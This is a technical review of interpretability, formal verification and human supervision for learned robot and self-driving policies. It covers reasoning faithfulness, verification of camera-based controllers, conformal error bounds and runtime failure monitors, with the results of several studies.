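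*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with about 10 billion weights, does respond to changes in its reasoning text. In one scene, the model approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but its reasoning mentioned the green light for traffic going straight, and it drove on. When the researchers replaced the text with a correct account of the arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop.

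A second network, trained to estimate word by word whether the reasoning was going wrong, then steered it towards better continuations. The share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the number of statements about braking more than doubled, the slowing that followed them almost tripled, and collisions fell from 46 to 32.

The safety benefit is less certain than this suggests. Over all 888 drives, the collision rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32% (from 144 collisions to 136), which is not statistically significant. Collisions in the 588 easier drives must therefore have risen slightly, from 98 to 104. The evidence that words affect braking is stronger, because the researchers changed only the text.

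The two results may not conflict. *CausalDriveBench* inserted reasons that clashed with the scene, while the steered reasons usually fitted it. A model might follow the text when the image is ambiguous but ignore text telling it to accelerate towards a parked lorry. If so, its reasons are faithful only in some situations. This might even be desirable in a car, but an operator could not rely on the text to override the car's mistakes.

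### Robot arms that give reasons

Karnik and colleagues also tested DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes new reasoning before every chunk of ten commands. When the reasoning said that the gripper would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as described in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and by no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. Some of the cases with little or no movement may not be mismatches, because "grasp the bowl" can describe a plan while the arm is still on its way. This explanation fits the release cases less well, because the gripper closed in 23.7% of them and opened in 8.7%.

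The researchers then replaced the text in 100 runs. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. Reversing the stated action, such as "release" for "grasp", also gave 91%. These differences could be due to chance, but 100 runs can't rule out a true effect of up to about ten percentage points. Editing the text did change the robot's movements, with gripper commands differing in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, but not in the direction the words described.

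Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, seem to contradict this with the same model. They used the LIBERO-Goal tasks, in which ten different goals share one scene, and systematically swapped object names, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They swapped names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, with 600 runs for each combination.

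| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | The reasoning it writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction, and correct reasoning raised its success by almost 48 points, with improvement on all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues had predicted in writing that success would recover to within 5 to 15 points of normal. The gap was 38 points, so the instruction evidently has its own influence, or the conflict between the two texts does harm.

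The 48 points may overstate what the reasoning contributes. "Turn on the cream cheese box" still contains "turn on", which fits only the stove. If the misleading reasoning had been removed and not replaced, the robot might have recovered some success from the verb alone. Trinh and colleagues list a run with empty reasoning among the controls they would add.

The studies disagree mostly because the researchers changed different words in different tasks. In an earlier round of tests, renaming the objects in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points in the Goal tasks but only 3 to 6 in the other three suites, where the scene reveals more of the task. Karnik and colleagues would probably have missed an effect that small in 100 runs. They also changed other claims, such as whether the robot was holding something. DeepThinkVLA apparently uses the object names in its reasoning when the image doesn't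 make the goal clear, but makes little use of what it writes about its gripper.

In some other models, the stated reasoning does affect what the robot does. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which GraspVLA received one task in its instruction and a different one in its reasoning. It completed the task in its reasoning in 94% of trials and never completed the instructed one. They also cite Zawalski and colleagues, whose robot's success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when people corrected its reasoning. An operator therefore needs to test a particular model to know whether its stated reasons affect its actions.

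### Concepts from inside a self-driving car

In September 2026, the driverless-car company Motional and MIT presented CW-Net ("concept-wrapper network"), a system that draws its explanations from the network that plans the car's path. It translates the planner's internal computation into concepts that people can understand. A preprint of the research had been public since November 2024. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes hard on a clear road while its passengers wonder why. The researchers installed CW-Net in a real car and found that the explanations helped the human driver predict what the car would do.

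According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the concepts faithfully describe the car's decisions. Drivers' better predictions are not enough to establish that. If a car slows down wherever the road narrows, and cyclists are common on narrow roads, a "cyclist nearby" display would help the driver predict when the car will slow down, even though the cyclists don't affect its speed. The decisive test is to overwrite the concept inside the network, keep the sensor data the same, and see whether the planned path changes. If the planner's decision has to pass through the concepts, this edit should work. If the concepts are only a readout beside the planner, they have the same weakness as a probe.

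### Which explanations have passed

Several methods have passed an intervention test on a policy, each for a narrow claim:

| What the explanation uses | Claim that held | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for planned moves (Bush and colleagues) | Where the agent and the boxes go next | Sokoban network |
| Activations at the instruction's position (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*) | Which task the robot pursues | Four of five robot models, in simulation |
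| Probes for the choice of object or grip (Buurmeijer and colleagues) | What the arm takes hold of | π0.5 on a real arm |
| Object names in the reasoning (Trinh and colleagues) | Which object the task concerns | DeepThinkVLA, where the scene allows several goals |
| Braking statements in the reasoning (Karnik and colleagues) | Whether the car slows down | Alpamayo 1.5, in simulation |

Heat maps have a weaker record. They have led researchers to real faults, such as the missing penalty in Ms. Pac-Man, but someone had to confirm each fault by other means.

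All the claims in the table concern what the policy is about to do or which goal it is pursuing. They are useful to an operator who wants to know whether the robot is going for the fork. They are less useful to an engineer trying to find out why the gripper closes short of the bowl, because none of these tests has distinguished a misjudged position from bad timing. Each result also applies only to the one or few models tested, in the situations tested. Companies that show a robot's reasoning to its operators could measure, for each kind of statement, how often changing the words changes the robot's behaviour. When a robot announces that its gripper is about to open, the operator needs that measurement to judge how far to rely on the announcement.

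## Whether guarantees survive when the input is a camera image

Most of the proofs described so far started from numbers such as a distance or a battery charge. A robot with a camera has to get these numbers from pixels.

The rules are about positions and people, so a proof requires a description of which images the camera can produce in each state, and nobody has a formula for that. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the example of an aircraft on a runway, where an engineer would have to define every possible image that looks like a runway. Verification researchers have mostly studied an easier problem, taking one image and letting every pixel change slightly. The resulting set of images is easy to define, but it leaves out skid marks and changes in lighting.

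### A proof that is worth as much as its error bound

Suppose a robot should follow a line, and x is its true distance from the line in metres. A network reads this distance from the camera image with an error e, and the controller corrects half of what the network reads:

```
x'  =  x − 0.5 × (x + e)  =  0.5x − 0.5e
```

If e is never larger than E in either direction, a robot within E of the line stays within E. If the robot is further away, its distance beyond E at least halves with every step. If E is 0.2 metres, a robot that starts 4 metres from the line is within 0.32 metres after five steps and within 0.204 metres after ten. No better guarantee is possible, because if the network always reads 0.2 metres too much, the robot settles 0.2 metres from the line on the other side.

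The same proof works for any error bound E. If low sun can make the reading wrong by 3 metres, the proof guarantees only that the robot ends up within about 3 metres of the line, and that position may be on the far side of a wall. Proving the guarantee is easier than establishing E, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence for E.

### A network that stands in for the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, while the second network learns to tell them apart. Their generator received the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two random numbers. The random numbers represented differences between pictures taken at the same distance and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

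The researchers then fed the generator's images into the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is few enough for reachability analysis. They divided the possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells and proved that an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second stays on the runway from any starting distance within the runway's limits, provided its heading is reasonably straight. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

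The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce. To check whether these include the real ones, Katz and colleagues calculated how far each of their 10,000 training images was from the closest image the generator could make. This is a sensible test of the generator, but it can't reveal conditions missing from the training images, which came from a flight simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers also narrowed the range of random numbers fed to the generator after seeing their first verification results, because extreme values often produced flawed images. That was a good reason, but it means they chose which images counted as "possible" partly after seeing those results.

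*SAVER* (2024) later tested the same aircraft and steering rule with random noise in every pixel of the images. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centre line with its heading 10 degrees off. After 100 metres of taxiing, its likelihood of being within 1 metre of the line was below 90%. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which did not cover noisy images.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the simplifications that made the taxiing proof manageable. The images were reduced from 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 colour values, to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale before the network received them. A smaller network also replaced the original generator.

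Cai, Fan and Bak introduced a harder test, in which a car has to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. They divided the distances up to 60 metres and the speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With a GAN producing grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, their method reached no conclusion for 38% of the cells. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, reached a conclusion for every cell, finding that the car is safe in 6,536 and can crash in 3,464. No controller could prevent most of these crashes. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed, and in just under a third of all the cells it cannot stop in time.

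For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a different generator, which takes physical quantities such as the lighting as input instead of random numbers. The proof therefore covers a stated range of conditions, and a safety certifier can ask whether the robot will ever work outside it. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, they had settled more than 80% of the cells. Nearly all the others had not yet been analysed.

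The colour proof uses a less accurate network than the benchmark's original, with an average error in distance of 0.38 metres instead of 0.17. But in ten hours of computing, the program could verify 120 cells with this network and only 10 with the original. An engineer may have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to prove safe.

Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and they state that they have no formal guarantee that its output matches that of the camera it replaces.

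### Camera models from geometry

In a simple scene, geometry can provide the connection. An ideal camera shows an object with a width, in pixels, of:

```
width in picture  =  focal length × real width / distance
```

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a package 0.4 metres wide and 1.9 to 2.1 metres away is between 95 and 105 pixels wide. This range follows from the camera's geometry, so calculating it requires no training images. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) construct a map from states to images that a verification program can bound. They prove that the resulting sets contain every state the modelled system can reach, and demonstrate the method on benchmark control problems.

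This approach assumes that the real picture follows the formula. The formula gives the edges of the package but not its reflection on a wet floor. Katz and colleagues doubt that an exact geometric map exists for most complicated scenes, so the approach suits a marked warehouse floor better than a kitchen.

### Counting the network's mistakes

A third approach ignores the images and records how often the network is wrong. Boeing's TaxiNet is a network for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It has 24 layers and takes the full colour images, so the proof for the 128-pixel network doesn't apply to it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran it on 11,108 images with known positions and sorted its readings of the aircraft's heading into three classes:

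| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the distance from the centre line. The tables replace both the camera and the network. At every step, the model draws a reading using the probabilities in the tables, the controller reacts to it and the aircraft moves. A standard program then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. The calculation takes less than a second for 30 steps, and a network with a thousand times as many weights would not slow it down.

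Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images, and that the test images are independent samples. They also model errors as independent from one reading to the next. But a shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network is wrong 32.5% of the time. The probability of three errors in a row is 3.4% if they are independent, and up to 32.5% if the first error persists. The calculated risk could therefore be much too low.

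The zero in the table is also doubtful. The network never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but the true rate of this error could still be about 0.14%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for such uncertainty, but left out the mistakes they had not observed. Even with those left out, the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

### Conformal prediction

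Conformal prediction provides the E of the first example from recorded errors. It makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, apply it to complete runs. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Run the robot N times, and record the true position and the network's reading at every step. These runs are the calibration set.
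2. Give each run a score, which is the largest error that occurred in it.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the failure rate α you can accept, and take the score in place (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This score is E.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, E is the 95th smallest score. If a new run is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It exceeds E only if it ranks among the five largest, so the error stays within E for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%. If E is 0.3 metres, a robot that starts within 0.3 metres of its line will stay within that distance in at least 95% of runs.

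The technical condition is called *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the N + 1 scores is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled the runs. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it.

Guaranteeing a low failure rate takes many runs. For α = 0.1%, the formula gives a position past the end of the list if there are fewer than 999 runs. For a failure rate of one in a million, the minimum is 999,999 runs.

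A single bound for all situations can also be far too cautious. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) points out that errors in camera-guided groups of robots grow towards the edge of the field of view, so a single bound must be large enough for the worst case everywhere. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions, calculate a bound for each and split the 5% among them. They tested this on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, while a neural network estimates its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the sets of reachable positions were 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that varied over time. The error bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

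### A thousand steps

Suppose an engineer calibrates single readings instead of whole runs and gets an error bound that fails once in 1,000 steps. At 20 images a second, the robot takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. Without knowing how the failures are related, the engineer can only add up their probabilities:

```
1,000 × 0.001  =  1
```

So the probability of at least one failure is at most 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the failures were independent, that probability would be 63%. To guarantee 95% for all 1,000 steps by adding the failure probabilities of each step, the bound could have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing at each step. That requires at least 19,999 calibration samples, and E would be close to the largest recorded error.

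Scoring whole runs avoids this because each run counts once, however many steps it has. But the guarantee then covers only one run, which was 90 steps in the hill-climbing test. If a robot does 20 runs in a shift, each with a 5% failure rate, the rates again add up to 100%.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, give a rule for joining stretches of operation in a model like the one for TaxiNet. If the probability of an accident is at most ε in each stretch, then over k stretches it is at most:

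```
1 − (1 − ε)^k
```

For ε = 1% and 50 stretches, this is 39%. The rule applies only if the aircraft ends each stretch in a condition at least as good as the one the proof assumed at the start of that stretch. Otherwise a slow drift towards the edge of the taxiway could make every stretch riskier than the last.

An error that exceeds its bound doesn't necessarily cause an accident. If the robot in the first example is on its line and one reading is wrong by 2 metres, the robot moves 1 metre away and then halves the distance with every correct reading. A long series of smaller errors in the same direction can be more dangerous, and a count of failed steps doesn't distinguish between these cases.

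### Other light, another place

Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network identified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the risk of the aircraft straying too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps. The table shows the worst case for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

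| Light in the two stretches | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

An engineer who had tested only in bright light would have calculated a 3% chance of straying for an aircraft that strays up to 55% of the time after sunset. Pooling the day and night images gives 30.7%, which is wrong for both. Using a separate table for each condition solves the problem for the conditions somebody anticipated, but the aircraft may also meet conditions nobody did, such as fog.

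Conformal prediction fails in the same way. If all 99 calibration runs took place by day, a run at night is not equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. Its error might exceed E every time, in which case the bound would hold 0% of the time instead of 95%. Nothing in the calculation would show this. Geng and colleagues' result doesn't show that a bound still holds when conditions change after calibration, because they calibrated on blurred images as well as testing on them. They describe the blur as a distribution shift, which it was relative to the images the network trained on.

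The robot can also cause the shift itself. A new policy may take it to places where the camera gets a poor view, so Geng and colleagues collect their calibration runs with the same controller they verify. This weakens one advantage of shields, which is that retraining the policy doesn't invalidate the shield's proof. Retraining may still invalidate a conformal bound on the measured distance, so a company would have to calibrate again after every update.

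In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check whether a safety guarantee from one environment holds in another. They first build a model like the one for TaxiNet, but with a range for each error probability, and calculate how safe the robot is in the worst case within those ranges. They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges. Together, these calculations give a guarantee such as 90% confidence that at least 95% of runs in the new environment will be safe.

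Peper and colleagues' method needs the robot's true positions in the new building, so someone has to measure them. The method calculates a confidence for each state, and they recommend using the median as the overall figure because states with little new data would otherwise make it very low. But the median can be high even when up to half of the states fit badly, and one such state is enough to cause an accident. Their theorem applies to the most cautious version of the method, not the one that uses the median.

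### When the assumption carries the weight

Critics can object that these methods only shift the problem to the bound on the camera's error. The proof for the line-following robot takes a few lines of algebra, but it assumes that the camera is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, and that claim rests on test runs, like any other claim about a black box. On this view, calling the result a "proof" gives a certifier more confidence than the evidence justifies.

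The objection is right about where the uncertainty lies, but measuring a camera's error is easier than testing a robot's safety. An engineer can push the robot around a building by hand and compare thousands of readings with measured positions without risking a collision. The proof then shows what these errors can lead to over a whole run, including combinations that never occurred in a test. Because the assumption is written down, a certifier can reject it, and a program can check for signs that it no longer holds. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects an image if the network's activations match patterns associated with large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and among these the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. This modest gain still leaves nearly a quarter of the accepted headings wrong. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures the same distance,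 would be a more convincing safeguard.

This reply works best for robots whose network estimates a position and passes it to a simple controller. π0.7 outputs no such estimate, so there is no error e to record and no table of mistakes to fill in. A generator could in principle be joined to π0.7 as it was to the taxiing network, but it would have to produce every image a camera could capture in a kitchen, and π0.7 would still be far too large to verify. The practical option is again a shield, which would need its own network for measuring distances, with its own calibration set. For a rule such as "no forks in the blender", the error to bound is the network's failure to detect a fork, and a laser scanner that measures distance correctly may also fail to detect it.

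## Whether a person can supervise a policy they cannot read

A company that can't prove its robot is safe can still have a person supervise it. That person can't read the policy either, and how much this matters depends on what they have to do.

A person could supervise a dishwasher-loading robot in several ways. They could approve its plan beforehand, which might be a list of steps such as "open the door" and "put the glasses in the top rack". They can take their time, but they need to know what each step means and whether the robot can carry it out, and the plan doesn't show how hard the gripper will squeeze. If they watch the robot and take over when needed, they may have only a second to see that a glass is about to break. If they answer the robot's questions, such as which rack the mugs belong in, they have more time because the robot waits, but they can't help if it doesn't ask. Correcting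 the robot so that it learns takes skill with the controls as well as knowledge of the task.

Watching is the hardest of these jobs, especially when one person has to watch several robots. A runtime monitor can help by warning the person when a run seems to be going wrong.

### What a monitor measures

The simplest monitors compare the current picture with pictures from successful runs and raise an alarm if the difference is large. But a policy can succeed even when the picture is unfamiliar. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested three such monitors on a simulated task in which robots close a box. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, and all three monitors raised a false alarm in every successful run.

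Other monitors look for disagreement among the actions a policy proposes. An engineer can run a policy such as π0.7 many times on the same picture and, because of its random starts, get a range of movements. A wide range isn't a problem in itself, since there may be two good ways around a cup. Agia's method, STAC, therefore checks whether the range changes over time. Each new chunk overlaps with the part of the previous chunk that the robot hasn't carried out yet, and STAC adds up the differences:

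```
score  =  sum over all new chunks of  D( old proposals, new proposals )
```

D measures how much the two sets of proposals differ for the period they share. It is close to zero if half the proposals go left of the cup and half go right both times, and large if nearly all went left a moment ago and nearly all go right now. The alarm threshold is the score that 95% of successful runs stay below. STAC misses many failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, such as when it puts the cup in the wrong place. It caught 44% of such failures in simulated tests.

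In *SAFE* (2025), a small network computes a failure score from the policy's last-layer activations. It learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks, and an engineer only has to label how each run ended. The study compares monitors by the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, where 50% is guessing. On simulated tasks that the monitors hadn't trained on, SAFE averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best monitor based on distances between activations, 71% for the best one based on the spread of sampled actions, and 65% for STAC. However, STAC had only 10 proposals per picture instead of the original 256, because sampling is slow with large models. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the extra sampling by combining a check for unfamiliar activations with a comparison of chunks that the policy has already produced.

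A monitor can also use a second model to judge the robot's progress. Agia gave GPT-4o a description of the task, a video of the run so far and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer. That delay is acceptable if the robot is stuck, but not if it is about to knock over a glass.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, get a faster estimate of progress from π0.5's own activations. They train a linear probe on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains, and compare this with how much should remain by then:

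```
lag  =  estimated share remaining  −  ( 1 − time elapsed / usual duration )
```

Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds and the robot gets stuck after 4. The probe's estimate of the fraction of the task remaining then stays at 0.8. If the alarm threshold is a gap of 0.2 between this estimate and the expected fraction, the alarm sounds at 8 seconds, when the expected fraction is 0.6 and the robot has been stuck for 4 seconds. The probe needs no failed runs for training and each check takes a few hundredths of a millisecond, but it can detect a delay only after the robot has fallen behind.

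### How many failures monitors catch, and how early

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran π0.5 in simulation 600 times, with equal numbers of successes and failures. They set each monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs and measured how many failures it had caught by different points in the run.

| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
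| SAFE, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| Second model, trained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |
| Second model, without that training | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |

Even at the end of the run, every monitor had missed more than a fifth of the failures. The table doesn't show whether the alarms were late, because some robots may have failed only near the end.

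Results on real robots are less consistent. In 120 runs with a real arm, the progress probe scored well on block stacking, at 0.87 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the picture to change the activations much. Oddly, the score for pouring rose to 0.84 when they left that task out of the probe's training. With only 20 runs per task, these scores may not be stable.

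Agia tested STAC and GPT-4o on a real robot that pushes a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC caught eight failures with one false alarm, and GPT-4o caught nine with no false alarms. Together they caught all ten with one false alarm, on average 9.6 seconds into the run. These are good results for monitors that never trained on failures, but one false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40%. Detection times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long the robot had already been failing. Agia says the method is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. GPT-4o's average detection time of 12.9 seconds apparently leaves out the wait for an answer, because it is shorter than the model's usual response time.

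Ahmed and colleagues measured the delay directly. Their monitor uses features from a sparse autoencoder, matched to facts such as "bowl grasped". In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, and the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. To check whether such monitors only detect that failed runs take longer, they also tested a rule that raises an alarm once a run outlasts 95% of successful ones. Its delays were 49 to 158 steps, compared with 10 to 28 for the features.

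On a real robot that puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about two seconds after something went wrong, so the alarm came roughly when the failure began. In a cup-stacking task, the monitor caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first.

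Two seconds is enough time to stop a robot from continuing with a lid it hasn't grasped, but it may not be enough to save a glass, because the person still has to look up, understand the situation and press the button.

### Why most alarms could be false

Half the runs in Agia's chair test and in the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues were failures, and Ahmed and colleagues moved objects until 30% of π0.5's simulated attempts failed. A robot that failed so often would be of little use in a factory. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 runs fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of good runs:

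| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failed runs | 9 | 1 |
| 990 good runs | 99 | 891 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are real. In a test with equal numbers of good and failed runs, 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. With the rates that Ahmed and colleagues measured in simulation, 99% and 3%, about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise no more than 9 false alarms in 990 good runs, a rate of 0.9%. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, an engineer would need about 330 good runs with no false alarms. The tests on real robots all had far fewer runs than that.

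Even so, the monitor could save a lot of work. If each run takes two minutes, 1,000 runs take 33 hours. The 108 alarms come about once every 18 minutes. If the person needs ten seconds to check each one, they spend a total of 18 minutes checking alarms instead of 33 hours watching runs. If the robot can pause safely while it waits, false alarms do little harm. But someone who sees eleven false alarms for every real one may get used to dismissing them and dismiss the real one too.

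An alarm that names the problem would be easier to judge. The system by Ahmed and colleagues has a language model write a short diagnosis from the named features. On the real stove task, the diagnosis was right in 3 of the 8 cases that could be checked. The main error was confusing a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had failed to put down in the right place. For OpenVLA in simulation, the diagnosis was right in 15 of 48 failures. A supervisor would do better to ignore the text and use the alarm as a reason to look at the robot.

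### Robots that ask for help

A robot that recognises its own uncertainty could ask for help before it acts. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for robots whose next step comes from a language model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the rule. The model scores several candidate actions, and the robot keeps those above a threshold chosen by conformal prediction from earlier examples. The robot acts if only one action is left and asks for help if there are several.

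Suppose someone says "Put the cup on the shelf" and there are two cups on the table. The language model gives the blue cup a probability of 0.50, the white cup 0.42 and a bowl 0.08. With a threshold of 0.2, both cups remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If the instruction had been "Put the blue cup on the shelf", the blue cup might have scored 0.95, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. The calibration ensures that the remaining options include the right action in, say, 95% of cases, as long as new situations resemble those used for calibration. A poor language model doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it makes the robot ask more often.

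Such a rule can miss failures, as an early surgical application shows. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested a system on 60 ambiguous requests to a surgical robot. The system worked out 35 correctly and flagged 16 as uncertain. It failed on the other 9 without flagging them, about one in five of the requests it didn't refer to a person.

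KnowNo also assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption:

1. The policy proposes several movements.
2. A second network predicts what the camera would see after each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words and compares it with the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above".
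4. If one outcome is left, the robot acts. If several are left, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take over, and later learns from what they did.

This distinguishes questions that anyone in the kitchen can answer from requests that need a trained operator. In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier ones without calibration. Its weak point is the second step, because if the predicted outcome is wrong, the robot will ask the wrong question or none.

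Robots can also ask for help when their policy is uncertain. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a network to recognise when a vision-language-action model needs help, using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. The network worked best when trained on labels that people had given to individual moments instead of whole runs. In *SAFE*'s tests, simple averages and maxima of such probabilities detected failures poorly, so how the probabilities change during a run may matter more than any single value.

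The robot also has to consider whom it is asking. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to estimate how well it would do alone and with help, given the operator's expertise, and to ask only if help is likely to be useful. The wording of the request matters too. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes earlier work by Tellex and colleagues in which the robot predicts how a listener will understand a request, so if there are two cups, it asks for "the white cup by the sink" instead of "the cup".

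All of these methods help only when the robot can detect its own uncertainty. If the soup has been moved but the policy still assigns high confidence to reaching for its old location, the robot will reach there without requesting help.

### Learning from corrections

When a person takes over, the recording shows how to recover from a situation the robot's own actions led to, which ordinary demonstrations rarely show. The best-known method, DAgger, has an expert label the situations the learner reaches with the right action and adds these labels to the training data. Later methods use other kinds of correction. According to *ESI* (2026), Sirius weights the robot's own actions and human interventions differently, and Yell At Your Robot learns from spoken corrections.

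People correct a robot in different ways, so *BEE* (2026) trains a network to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent people are in each direction. If everyone lowers the gripper by the same amount but some move it left and others right, the robot has to stay close to the height people chose but can find the best sideways position by reinforcement learning. In three real-world tasks, BEE averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and needed the fewest interventions.

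Taking over from a robot that plans in chunks is awkward, because the policy may not be able to produce the movement the person wants. *RoboPrompt* (2026) suggests following the person closely at first, then gradually returning control to the policy over the next few chunks. Correcting a robot also takes a lot of labour. *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that most correction methods need a physical robot and an operator every time, which limits how many people can contribute at once.

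Corrections are the strongest reason to keep people involved, because they make future failures less likely even when they come too late to prevent the current one. However, the robot learns only from failures that someone noticed, and an intervention after a false alarm may teach it to abandon a movement that would have worked.

### Whether explanations help the supervisor

A person who could predict the policy's behaviour would need fewer alarms. Marfil and colleagues expect people to come to trust robots that explain themselves, but trust is useful only if it matches what the robot can do.

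Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested this with real results from robot arms. They recruited 112 people online and used answers from 101. Each person judged 16 tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the fridge, and then watched a video of a success or a failure. Beforehand, they saw different combinations of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the same two facts for a similar task.

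Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. The researchers inferred people's predictions from ratings of confidence and counted "neutral" as predicting failure, which may have understated their accuracy. The "estimates" were also the robots' actual success rates, and a real robot's estimate would be less accurate.

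Descriptions of likely failures did not significantly improve predictions, but they made people feel better informed, and most participants called them useful. Knowing that the robot tends to drop bottles could still help a supervisor decide where to look, but the study didn't test that. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot put soup cans on a shelf and also rated all four kinds of information as useful. The researchers did not measure these participants' predictions.

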